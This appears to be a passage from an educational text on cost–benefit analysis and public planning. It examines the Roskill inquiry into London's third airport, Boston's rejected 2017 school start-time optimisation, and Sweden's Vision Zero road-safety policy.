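The Commission had two estimates for passengers' time, and the third row depends on which one the total included. Either way, Foulness was cheaper on everything except passengers' journeys. Without the cost of their time, it would have been only £4 million more expensive than Cublington on the lower estimate and £36 million cheaper on the higher one. Viscount Simon also concluded from the report's summary table that passengers' costs alone had made Foulness the more expensive site. He had an interest in the outcome, as chairman of a company promoting an airport and seaport at Foulness, but the figures support his conclusion. According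 to Leatherland, the capital costs of the two airports and their road and rail links differed by only £6 million.

Several peers found it absurd that passengers' time should decide the matter. The train from King's Cross would take 39 minutes to Cublington and 44 to Foulness, and Leatherland asked what anyone would do with the extra five minutes. But the Commission expected more than 20 million passengers a year at Foulness by 1991, and five minutes for each of them is about 1.7 million hours a year. The King's Cross comparison leaves out travellers from the Midlands, who would have had to travel much further to Foulness than to Cublington. A few minutes may be useless to most passengers but still determine whether some catch the last train home, so small delays matter. It is less clear that many small delays should together outweigh the loss of a village.

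The cost of passengers' time depends on the number of passengers, the extra minutes and the value of an hour. The first two are unknown facts, and the third is partly factual, because analysts can observe what travellers pay to save time. But analysts cannot show by observation that a traveller's pound should count the same as a villager's. A method based on willingness to pay gives more influence to a wealthy passenger, who may pay more to save an hour than a farm worker could afford to pay for a quiet garden.

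Simon also objected to who would gain and who would lose. The Commission had accepted that people should be free to buy air travel if they also covered its social costs, but at Cublington passengers would have a cheaper journey while the people nearby put up with the noise. Economists often defend adding up such gains and losses by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Silkin pointed out that under the law at the time, families who suffered the worst noise would receive no compensation unless the authorities bought their homes.

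The estimates were also uncertain. Silkin said the report gave a margin of error of about £50 million, and he subtracted it from the extra cost of Foulness. This was a mistake, because the report could equally have underestimated that cost. Speakers also proposed adding items that the report had left out. Leatherland suggested crediting Foulness with 13,000 acres of new land at £20,000 an acre, or £260 million. He gave no source for that price, but an entry of that size would have reversed the result.

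### A price for noise

Noise has no market price, so the Commission's analysis relied on how noise affects house prices. Suppose a house under a flight path sells for £5,400 and an otherwise identical house that is not under one sells for £6,000. The £600 difference is an estimate of what a buyer would pay to avoid the noise. Analysts can multiply the loss per house by the number of houses affected to get a total.

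This is a reasonable start, because it relies on what people do when their own money is at stake. But the buyer of the noisy house probably minds noise less than most people do. Someone who has lived in a village for 40 years may lose far more than £600 if they stay, and more than the market price of the house if they leave. Silkin noted that the Commission allowed for the loss from leaving by adding an extra sum for people forced out of their homes.

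House prices also miss noise that people hear away from home. Leatherland complained that the analysis included damage to houses but none to factories, offices or shops. Lord Dowding described a walk in Kew Gardens, where an aircraft passed every two minutes and made speech impossible for 20 to 30 seconds. That noise would not have changed the price of his house in central London. According to Hansard, Lord Jellicoe, who opened for the government, asked whether movements in house prices were enough or whether the social effects of noise deserved a higher value.

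Foulness had less of an advantage on noise than its position by the sea would suggest. The Commission expected Luton Airport to close if the new airport went to Cublington but to keep growing if it went to Foulness, so it counted the noise at Luton against Foulness. Simon thought the government could stop Luton from expanding. In Friend's strategic choice approach, Luton's future was an uncertainty about a related decision, but the Commission treated it as a forecast.

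### The church at Stewkley

A popular story about the inquiry concerns the Norman church at Stewkley, a village near Cublington. In the usual version, the Commission valued the church at £51,000, the amount of its fire insurance.

Jellicoe told the Lords that choosing Cublington would mean sacrificing the church, but he listed it among the things nobody could value precisely. Leatherland quoted the Commission's statement that it had found no practical way to put a money value on preserving the countryside. Even if someone working on the inquiry did use the insurance figure of £51,000, it can hardly have affected the recommendation, because it is about one two-thousandth of the £100 million gap between the sites.

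The insured value would be a poor measure of the church's worth in any case, because fire insurance covers the cost of repairs or rebuilding, and a rebuilt church would not be 800 years old.

The Commission did not put everything into pounds. According to Hansard, Anthony Crosland, the minister who had set it up, told the Commons that page after page of the report dealt with noise, regional planning and the environment, and he rejected the charge that its conclusions rested entirely on a dubious cost–benefit analysis. The Commission thought that Foulness might be the better site on planning grounds. It had to weigh that judgement against a total in pounds, and nothing in the total showed how to do so.

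### Two plans, two reasons for failure

Cublington had almost no chance once the report appeared. The prime minister, Edward Heath, told officials that he already had "very clear ideas" about what to do, but that he would read the report first. He thought that environmental damage at an inland site must outweigh any small financial advantage. According to Needham's *Maplin*, Treasury officials still preferred Cublington and considered the case against Foulness conclusive, because an airport at Foulness would need subsidies and the airlines did not want to move there.

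Heath's colleagues also had a more practical reason. Needham shows that, after the debates, a ministerial committee concluded that there was no chance of Parliament approving Cublington. The Cabinet chose Foulness in March 1971. According to Hansard, one peer had warned against letting the rejection of Cublington push the government into the Commission's second choice. His warning was sensible, because showing that one plan is unacceptable does not show that the alternative is good.

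The Foulness plan, by then known as Maplin, failed mainly because the facts changed. The Commission had forecast 482,000 flights at London's airports in 1980 and capacity for 478,000, a shortage of less than 1 per cent. In 1973 the new Civil Aviation Authority raised the forecast to 488,000 but estimated that better use of the existing runways would allow 502,000. Aircraft were getting larger and quieter, and the oil crisis of 1973 made flying more expensive. By 1974 the estimated cost of Maplin was £650 million, more than double that of the next alternative. The new Labour government cancelled it in July. London's airports handled 40 million passengers in 1980, compared with the Commission's forecast of 56.6 million.

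Crosland had pointed out in 1971 that the Commission drew up its shortlist before it studied when London would need the airport, so it looked only for sites with room for four runways. The Commission's own forecasts showed that even the third runway would not be ready until 1995. Crosland accepted part of the blame, because he had helped to write the terms of reference. An analyst can price every effect correctly and still recommend a bad project if the shortlist leaves out the best option, which in this case was to build nothing yet.

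Better forecasts could therefore have prevented the Maplin project, but they would not have settled the dispute over Cublington, where people disagreed about how much countryside was worth losing for cheaper journeys. The political history is more complicated, since Heath's government also faced a miners' strike and rebellions by its own MPs, but the two failures would still have needed different remedies.

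### Does every choice imply a price?

The inquiry divided academics as well as politicians. Peter Self, a professor of public administration, called the exercise "nonsense on stilts". Hansard records that Lord Henley repeated the phrase with approval in the Lords, applying it to the attempt to quantify what nobody can quantify. The economist Edward Mishan also attacked the inquiry, in *What is wrong with Roskill?* (1970), but he thought that economists should do cost–benefit analysis better, and he went on to write a textbook on it.

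*Cost‑Benefit Analysis in Transport* recounts how Alan Williams, another economist, defended the method in 1973 against the charges that it was a "bastard science" and an "insidious poison in the body politick". Its defenders argue that every decision puts a price on things, even if nobody writes the price down. Suppose a government accepts the figures in the analysis. If it still pays £100 million more for Foulness, it must think that the things an airport would destroy and the analysis left out are worth at least £100 million more at Cublington than at Foulness. If it chooses Cublington, it must think that the difference is at most £100 million.

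Writing the values down also lets other people object to them. Because the Commission had published its figures, Simon and Leatherland could show that the value placed on passengers' time had decided the result. Nobody could have done the same for the earlier choice of Stansted, which Lord Henley said was made in "the back corridors of Whitehall". Explicit prices can also expose inconsistency. If one department spends £100 million to protect a valley while another refuses £1 million to protect a similar one, moving money between them could save more countryside for the same sum. The same argument applies, more uncomfortably, to what governments spend on preventing deaths.

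This defence is strong, but it proves less than it seems to. A choice gives only an upper or a lower limit for V, and that limit may be far from any figure the government would defend. Even the limit is valid only if the government made the choice for the reasons assumed. Heath's ministers may have paid the extra £100 million partly to avoid a defeat in Parliament, in which case the sum is not the value they placed on the Vale of Aylesbury. An implied price is also a poor guide to the next decision if the people who made the original choice never thought of it as setting a price.

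The method has worked well elsewhere. Kay gives the example of London's Victoria line, an underground railway that brought in little extra revenue. Economists showed that the time it saved and the congestion it relieved were worth far more than it cost, and Kay thinks 50 years of use have proved them right. Time savings dominated that calculation too. But building the line did not require demolishing a medieval village, and many of the people who gained were Londoners who also helped to pay for it.

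British officials still price airports this way. The Department for Transport's *Heathrow expansion appraisal report* estimates the benefits of expanding Heathrow at between £29.2 billion and £42.4 billion. Most of the difference depends on whether expansion would raise costs for Heathrow's passengers. The benefits to passengers are £35.5 billion if it would not and £25.3 billion if it would. The total includes only the wider economic effects that the department's models can convert into money. Giving a range is more candid than giving a single figure, but a minister must still decide how much to allow for whatever the models leave out.

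### Hard to price, or the wrong thing to price

Some effects, such as aircraft noise, are hard but not impossible to price. People pay to avoid noise, and better studies of house sales, or surveys of people who live under flight paths, would improve the estimate and leave less of the objective unmeasured.

Putting a price on the church may be a different kind of mistake. If an analyst asked the villagers of Stewkley how much money they would accept for it, some might refuse to answer, and the analyst might conclude that they wanted more money. But a villager might think that no sum could be right, because the church is not theirs to sell and they hold it in trust for people not yet born. Similarly, a judge who turns down a bribe is not asking for a larger one, because a bribe of any size is no reason for a verdict. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects to the method partly because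 it applies a common measure to things that nobody has experience of measuring together.

Refusing to name a price for something does not make it infinitely valuable. The same villager might agree to lose the church if that were the only way to save a hundred lives. Parishes also have to divide limited money between the roof and the poor. Those who reject prices therefore still need some way to compare. They can hold a public inquiry, take a vote, or give certain buildings legal protection that only Parliament can lift. These procedures take account of people's reasons as citizens, whereas a survey of willingness to pay measures only what they would spend within their budgets. The procedures are slower than a survey, and they can favour whoever is best organised.

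Lord Greenwood, one of the critics in the Lords, quoted a journalist who had compared the analysis to adding apples to pears and giving the answer in oranges. That is a little unfair, because a greengrocer can add apples to pears by using their prices, and everyone accepts that fruit is for sale. The objection has more force for the church, because there is no such agreement that it can be priced.

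### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Two values are incommensurable if no one can measure them on a common scale. Some comparisons are still possible. Nearly everyone would agree that losing a whole valley is worse than making one passenger a minute late, even without a common unit. Comparison becomes difficult when the losses on each side are large.

Suppose a minister who has studied all the evidence cannot say that either Cublington or Foulness is better. An engineer then finds a way to build Foulness for £1 million less. The cheaper Foulness is certainly better than the original plan, but the minister may still be unable to say that it is better than Cublington. In that case the two sites were not equally good, because if they had been, any improvement to Foulness, however small, would have made it the better site. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it succeeds,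 one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another.

One reply is that the minister doesn't know enough. If someone can't tell which of two distant hills is taller, putting a brick on one of them won't help, but one hill may well be taller. Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald", and has no sharp boundary in close cases.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls parity. Her argument can be adapted to the airport. If Foulness were expensive enough, it would be plainly worse than Cublington, and so comparable with it. Its cost could then be reduced by £1 million at a time until it reached the real figure. It is hard to believe that any single saving of £1 million could make the two sites incomparable. If no step does, the real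 Foulness is also comparable with Cublington, and the two are on a par. Critics can answer that arguments by small steps are unreliable, since the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes.

The diagnosis affects what the minister should do next. Another study might help if the trouble is ignorance, but if the sites are on a par, there is no best site for more research to find. Chang thinks people can then commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. This is an attractive account of choosing a career, but it is harder to apply to a government, because the effects of committing to Cublington would have fallen mostly on people who did not share that commitment.

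Analysts can represent this kind of indecision with a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the minister cannot give an exact figure for V but is sure that it lies between £50 million and £150 million. One site then counts as better only if it is better at every value in that range. Foulness would be better at every value if it cost £20 million more than Cublington, and worse at every value if it cost £200 million more. If it cost £100 million more, the sites would be unranked, and reducing the difference to £99 million would not change that. The range therefore reproduces the small-improvement argument without assuming a mysterious relation between values.

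A partial ordering is more honest than a single total, and it can still eliminate sites that lose to another one at every value, as the Pareto frontier at the worked junction does for signal timings. But it leaves the choice among the remaining sites open, and careless choices among them can add up to a loss. Suppose the minister starts with Foulness, which costs £90 million more than Cublington. Switching to Cublington is permissible because the two are unranked. If the difference then rises to £110 million, switching back is permissible too. After these two permissible decisions, the country has the site it started with and is £20 million poorer.

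The minister can avoid this by remembering the earlier choice and refusing a worse version of an option already given up. That rule prevents waste but does not help with the first decision. A program that used the minister's range for V and the Commission's figures would return both Cublington and Foulness, and someone would still have to choose between them.

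## Boston's school start times: a computed plan that parents rejected

In 2017 the public school district in Boston, Massachusetts, had 125 schools. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* quotes a count of 1 followed by 120 zeroes for the possible timetables. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used an optimiser to search them, and the School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved a policy based on the team's method. Parents protested when they saw the new start times, and the district withdrew them within the month.

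Earlier that year the same team had worked out new bus routes, which the district adopted. The two projects used similar mathematics, but people largely agreed on what they wanted from the bus routes.

### Fifty fewer buses

Boston spends more than a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport. According to The 74, an education news site, planning the routes used to take ten staff members 3,000 hours. The district held an open competition for a better method, and Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT won it. The aim was to carry the same students with fewer buses, without making them walk or ride longer.

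Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe their algorithm, BiRD (Bi-objective Routing Decomposition). It has four steps:

1. The program assigns each student to a stop within walking distance, using few stops.
2. For each school, it builds many possible trips by starting at a random stop and adding others until the bus is full or the ride is too long. It then picks a small set of trips that covers every stop. It does this several times, with different trade-offs between the number of buses and the time students spend on them.
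3. It chooses one set of trips for each school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school.
4. It works out a full itinerary for each bus.

The third step brought most of the improvement. Suppose a school can use five long trips or six short ones. The long trips use one fewer bus, but they finish too late for those buses to serve another school. If a second school needs six buses, the two schools need 11 with the long trips but only six with the short ones, because the same buses can serve both. In tests, giving the program two sets of trips per school to choose from improved its results by 20 per cent.

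BiRD's routes for Boston needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had planned by hand. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, to make the change easier, and saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Two years after the competition, the news site The 74 reported that about 620 buses were in use, roughly 90 more than BiRD's routes needed.

Even this problem required somebody to choose a weight, because the first step minimises the number of stops plus that weight times the total distance students walk. But there was a maximum walking distance, and few people would object to removing a bus if nobody's journey got longer.

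### Turning school hours into penalties

A bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. Since 1990 Boston's schools had started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Schools were originally supposed to rotate through these times every five years, which would have shared out the bad ones, but the district never enforced this policy. Bertsimas and colleagues found that elementary schools (for children up to about 11) started later in wealthier neighbourhoods. Teenagers from poorer families were more likely to start before 7:30.

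The district also had a medical reason to change its start times. Teenagers' body clocks shift during puberty, which makes it hard for them to fall asleep early, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that their schools start no earlier than 8:30. In Boston, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, partly because many schools had lengthened their day by 40 minutes.

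The MIT model gave every possible timetable a total penalty to minimise:

Σₐ ηₐ Σ cₐ(S, t, S′, t′)

Here a is one of the district's aims and ηₐ is its weight. The penalty cₐ depends on the times t and t′ given to two schools, S and S′, and the second sum runs over every pair. Some penalties concern only one school, such as the one for starting a high school at 7:30. For equity, the model can penalise the squared gap between two groups' average satisfaction, which depends on pairs of schools.

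The cost of buses needed a proxy, since nobody could compute full routes for every timetable. The team used the gap between the end of one trip and the start of another. If the gap is Δ minutes and T is the longest useful gap, the penalty is

−(1 − Δ/T) for Δ between 0 and T, and 0 otherwise.

With T at 30 minutes, a gap of 10 minutes gives −0.67, a reward for trips that one bus can easily combine. Used alone, this proxy bunched school start times in the middle of the morning, which increased the number of buses. The team could see the mistake by counting the buses, and added a reward for spreading the start times out. It had no similar way to check for mistakes about families' preferences.

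### What the surveys and meetings asked

Boston Public Schools asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals. The scale ran from 1 for "strongly dislike" to 7 for "strongly like", according to the district's *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but parents disagreed even within the same school.

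The modellers rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0, because some people gave high marks to everything and others gave low marks. But the rescaling also removed information about how much people cared. Suppose one parent's lowest and highest marks are a 6 for 7:15 and a 7 for 8:30, while another's are a 1 for 7:15 and a 7 for 8:30. Both parents end up with 0 for 7:15 and 1 for 8:30, even though the second might lose a job over the earlier start and the first would barely notice it.

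The district also decided to count a parent's answer twice as much as a staff member's. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so the survey was a weaker guide to what their families wanted.

Officials eventually stopped trying to maximise satisfaction. Each extra point on the preference score could require dozens more buses, and any start time would have had opponents at any school. One parent, quoted in the presentation, suggested taking preferences "largely off the table". The district turned to broader aims that had come up in its meetings. It wanted high schools to start after 8:00 and elementary schools to finish before 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-needs students, spend money saved on buses in classrooms, and achieve all these aims equitably.

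The presentation claims that the district had "engaged" about 20,000 people, but about half of that total is website views. Still, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered the survey, and more than 300 people attended 17 events, which is a serious consultation by most standards. Its weakness was that the survey asked what people thought of each start time, but not how large a change they could manage or what they would give up to avoid one.

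### Sixteen days in December

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017. NBC Boston reported that 105 of the 125 schools would have new times the following autumn. Some elementary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, according to The Regulatory Review. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that start times at 17 elementary schools would change by two hours or more.

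| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |

The first two rows come from Bertsimas and colleagues and the third from The Regulatory Review. The team also estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

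Many parents focused on the new start time for their own child's school. A school that started at 7:15 might finish at 1:15, and somebody would have to look after the children until their parents came home. One parent calculated that care for two children from 3:25 to 6:00 already cost over $700 a month at a local centre, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. Families with children at several schools faced a different start time at each, and some teenagers would finish too late for their jobs.

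An online petition drew nearly 9,000 signatures. At a meeting on 13 December, protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the goal had been to make the most equitable decisions for the whole system, according to WBUR (2017). Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, threatened to vote against the schools' budget, and she and four other councillors asked the district to reconsider.

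Chang first defended the policy and arranged ten more public meetings. But on 22 December he dropped the new times for the coming year. He wrote in a letter, reproduced in Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*, that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". WGBH reported that officials still planned to consider changes for later years.

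### Two meanings of equity

The district thought the plan was fair because it spread benefits and burdens evenly across racial groups. About 54 per cent of students in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the time most families liked. Under the existing schedule, this was the most common slot only among white students.

Lawyers for Civil Rights, the Boston branch of the NAACP and a community organisation rejected this reasoning in their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*. The groups supported later high school starts but pointed out that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same change would harm their families more. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00.

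These figures look inconsistent with the district's, but the ages of the students may explain the difference. Enrolment numbers for the following school year, in Boston Public Schools' *BPS at a Glance*, allow a rough check. If a third of the pupils up to grade 5 and 54 per cent of all students started between 8:00 and 9:00, then about 74 per cent of those in grades 6 to 12 must have done so, which is plausible for a plan designed to help teenagers. The plan could therefore have treated races equally while moving much of the inconvenience from older children to younger ones. In a post titled *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, the parents' group QUEST objected that fewer students in every racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. That would also be consistent with this explanation if the group was referring to elementary schools.

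An analyst could have measured how much harder a 7:15 start is for families with inflexible jobs, and the model could have penalised early starts more heavily at those families' schools. The district would still have had to decide whether to equalise start times or the hardship they cause, and how much to inconvenience young children so that teenagers could sleep longer.

### Why parents rejected the plan

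Some observers blame poor communication. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, signed a newspaper article against the plan and later met the modellers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) came to think that people would have judged the new timetable to be better overall if they had understood its aims. The benefits had sounded vague, while the harm to each family was specific. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that few parents had thought about the link between school hours and teenagers' sleep.

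Better explanations would probably have won the plan some support, but the civil rights groups and the councillors already understood its main benefit and said they welcomed it. They objected to its drawbacks, and a clearer explanation might only have made those more obvious.

People may also mind losing something more than they value gaining it, a tendency called loss aversion. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students. The owners typically wanted about twice as much to sell a mug as other students would pay for one. Economists still dispute how much of this gap comes from the design of such experiments. If loss aversion applies to school hours, it could turn a timetable's net gain into a net loss. Suppose 1,000 families gain 10 points each and 700 lose 10 each. The net gain is 3,000 points, but if losses count double, there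 is a net loss of 4,000.

Existing arrangements also have practical value. A parent who has negotiated working hours around a 9:30 start may have to find a new job or a new childminder, and it would be wrong to treat that burden as a psychological quirk. But it may fade after a year, while each new class of teenagers would benefit from more sleep. How long the disruption lasts is a question of fact. Families were also not always attached to the times they had. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents named 7:30 as their favourite.

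Another possible explanation is political. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15 per cent of families were white. The old timetable favoured wealthier neighbourhoods, and withdrawing the plan preserved it. Applying the table's percentages to the next year's enrolment suggests that about 11,000 high school students would have moved to a start after 8:00, more than the number of signatures on the petition. Few of them seem to have campaigned for the plan, while families facing a two-hour change had a stronger reason to turn up at a meeting.

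Still, a photograph shows only who came to one protest, and poorer families may have stayed away because they were at work. Organisations that represented many of them also opposed the plan. Unequal influence probably helped the protesters win so quickly, but it does not show that their complaint was a pretext for protecting their privilege.

For a modeller, the most useful explanation is that the aim of avoiding large changes had hardly come up in the discussion before the plan revealed it. It is not among the six themes the district drew from its meetings, though the presentation quotes a teacher at a 9:30 school who wrote "please don't change us!" After the times came out, Wu proposed that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. In his letter, Chang gave disruption as the reason for withdrawing the plan.

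The software could have handled this. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for departing from current times among the options they explored with the district. Wu's rule would also have been a simple constraint,

|t − t₀| ≤ 60 minutes,

where t₀ is the school's existing time. A high school could still have moved from 7:30 to 8:30. But a 9:30 elementary school could have moved no earlier than 8:30, so the buses would have needed other schools to fill the early slot, or the district would have needed more buses. In The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman expects that more stability would have meant less equity. The new constraint would have removed the most extreme changes and started an argument about who should pay for that.

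### Wicked problems

In the 1973 essay *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called most public policy problems "wicked". A chess problem or an equation is "tame", because people can state it fully before they start and recognise a solution when they find one. People cannot fully state a wicked problem in advance, because what they need to know depends on the solutions they have in mind. Parents in Boston, for example, found out what they thought of a two-hour change when somebody proposed one.

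Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems. Nothing shows planners that they have found the answer, so they stop when they run out of time or money. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Every attempt has consequences, so planners cannot experiment freely. Each explanation of the problem also points to a different remedy. Boston's elementary pupils finished late partly because the district had lengthened the school day, partly because it had a limited number of buses, and partly because families could choose schools across the city, which made the bus routes longer. These causes could have suggested, respectively, a shorter day, a bigger budget or more neighbourhood schools. The MIT model held all three causes fixed and changed the timetable.

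Critics of the idea of "wicked problems" accept that such problems are difficult. John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that people apply the label too loosely, and that problems vary in how complex they are and how deeply the people involved disagree. In 2019, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued that the sharp contrast with "tame" problems relied on an oversimplified view of science, and suggested asking how well structured a problem is instead. Another worry is that officials can use the label as an excuse, since nobody can blame them for failing to solve a problem that has no solution.

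The Boston case partly supports the critics. Routing the buses was close to a tame problem, and solving it saved money even though the start times remained in dispute. The attempt was also reversible, because the district could publish a timetable, learn from the reaction and withdraw it before any child had to get up earlier. But Rittel and Webber were right about the order of events. The district collected people's aims before computing the plan, yet the missing aim appeared only at the end.

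### Plans that are nearly the best

Modellers can prepare for aims missing from their objective by producing more than one plan. The most familiar way is to vary the weights and show the trade-offs. The MIT team explored tens of thousands of combinations for the district, and officials first saw the trade-offs clearly in its graph of satisfaction against the number of buses. Families had no similar tool before the vote. The Boston Globe later published a simulation that let readers vary the priorities, which Ito thought would have been extremely useful at the start.

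Varying the weights explores only the aims already in the model. In 1979 E. Downey Brill, an engineer, argued that models of public problems always leave something out, so the plan people would like best may not even lie on the model's Pareto frontier. He proposed using optimisation to find plans that score almost as well as the best one but differ from it as much as possible. The approach is now called modelling to generate alternatives. Brill and two colleagues published a method for it in 1982. The program first finds the lowest cost, f*. It then solves a second problem:

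minimise the number of choices shared with earlier plans,
subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*,

where f(x) is the cost of plan x and ε is the extra cost that planners are willing to consider.

An imaginary district has a high school and two elementary schools, Ash and Birch. The high school now starts at 7:30, and the district wants it to start after 8:00. Each of the three time slots must have one school.

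| Timetable | High school | Ash | Birch | Buses | Largest change for an elementary school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 24 | – |
| Fewest buses | 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 20 | 2 hours |
| One bus more | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 21 | 1 hour |
| Two buses more | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 22 | 1 hour |
| Three buses more | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 23 | 2 hours |

An ordinary optimiser returns the timetable with 20 buses, which moves Birch's start time by two hours. If the planners accept up to 10 per cent more buses, the limit is 22. The program then finds the 22-bus timetable, which gives every school a different start time from the cheapest plan. When it searches again, it finds the 21-bus timetable. This could never be the best plan on the stated aims, because it starts the high school at the same time as the cheapest plan and needs one more bus. But it keeps Birch's start time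 unchanged, and a parent who saw all three timetables might point out that this matters. Parents at Ash, whose children would start at 7:30 under the 21-bus plan, might still prefer the cheapest one.

Energy researchers often use the method to plan which power stations, storage and transmission lines to build. In 2021 Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied it to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system. Allowing costs to rise by only 0.5 per cent opened up a wide range of possible investments. To keep costs within 10 per cent of the minimum, however, the system needed wind power, on land or at sea, with some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. Knowing this is useful when local people object to a particular wind farm or power line. The study shows that different plans exist at similar cost, but it does not show that people who see them reach better decisions.

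### A second attempt in San Francisco

The closest thing to a practical test came from San Francisco, where Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian of Yale on the start times of 133 schools. According to UVA Darden, Delarue's business school, they wanted plans that were "good enough" rather than the best. With a simpler estimate of bus costs, they could produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had taken in Boston. They narrowed the options to a few thousand reasonable timetables. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add conditions and see which timetables were left.

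The district began work in December 2020 and had new times by April 2021. Schools would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together, and the district would save nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. A year after the change, a survey of elementary school parents and staff suggested that a majority approved.

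This is encouraging, particularly because it involved some of the same modellers and a very similar problem. But San Francisco had two advantages. A California law required most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, so the state had already settled the most important trade-off and turned it into a constraint. The pandemic had also closed classrooms, so families would have to reorganise their mornings anyway. The account comes from the researchers' side, and no similar district went through the same process without the spreadsheet, so it is impossible to say how much the tool contributed to the success.

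In San Francisco, officials rather than families explored the timetables, so the case does not test Goodman's suggestion that families should be able to try the model themselves. Boston's officials have used a similar approach on a smaller scale. Bertsimas and Delarue report in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that in summer 2021 the district used a simplified model to compare the costs of several ways to assign special-needs students to schools for a five-week programme.

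A newer project on San Francisco's school zones tries to involve the people affected. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation* explains that planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map, which limits how much influence people have. Here, the program draws a map, people react to it, and a language model turns their comments into constraints for the next map. According to the University of Michigan, the program has so far supported only preliminary discussions. It also records each person's preferences separately, so someone would still have to combine different families' reactions into one map.

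## Sweden's Vision Zero: a limit in place of a trade-off

California's law on high school hours turned one of San Francisco's disputes into a constraint before the modellers began. Sweden's parliament tried something similar with road deaths in 1997. Under a policy called Vision Zero, planners would design roads on which a mistake kills nobody, instead of asking how many deaths a faster road was worth.

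### What a death costs on paper

Road planners elsewhere usually trade deaths against time and money, using the same cost–benefit methods as the inquiry into London's airport. They multiply the number of deaths a scheme should prevent by the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their individual risks that add up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

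The current American figure is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. Economists mostly estimate it from wages, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that need similar skills:

value of a statistical life = (extra pay per year)/(extra risk of death per year).

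If workers accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 for an extra $1,420 a year, the value is $14.2 million. The department raises the figure each year in line with prices and real incomes.

The estimate also depends on which studies analysts trust. The department started with $2.5 million in 1993, according to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). After a new review of the research, Trottenberg and Rivkin's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) put it at $9.1 million for 2012. American prices rose by about 60 per cent over that period, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

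Suppose an hour of a driver's time is worth $20. At $14.2 million a death, a higher speed limit that causes one extra death a year is worth having if it saves more than 710,000 hours a year. That is about 81 years, roughly a lifetime, saved a few minutes at a time over millions of journeys. The value of a statistical life is therefore a weight, like w in the worked junction example. Better wage studies cannot settle whether a driver's saved minutes should ever count against a stranger's death, because they measure only what workers accept for risking their own lives.

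### Speeds that a body can survive

The Swedish government's proposal started from the premise that deaths and serious injuries on the roads "can never be acceptable", according to the European Transport Safety Council's newsletter *Visions, Targets & Strategies* (1997). Parliament approved the proposal on 9 October 1997, by a large majority according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Origin and Background Vision Zero*. Belin and Tillgren give the long-term goal as "no one should be killed or seriously injured as a result of traffic accidents".

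Vision Zero's planners accept that people will make mistakes and try to keep the energy of every crash below what the human body can absorb, according to a research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2007). A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 50 km/h it has 2.8 times as much as at 30 km/h. In 1999 Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Narelle Haworth published a set of speed limits based on this principle.

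| Worst crash that the road allows | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits another from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

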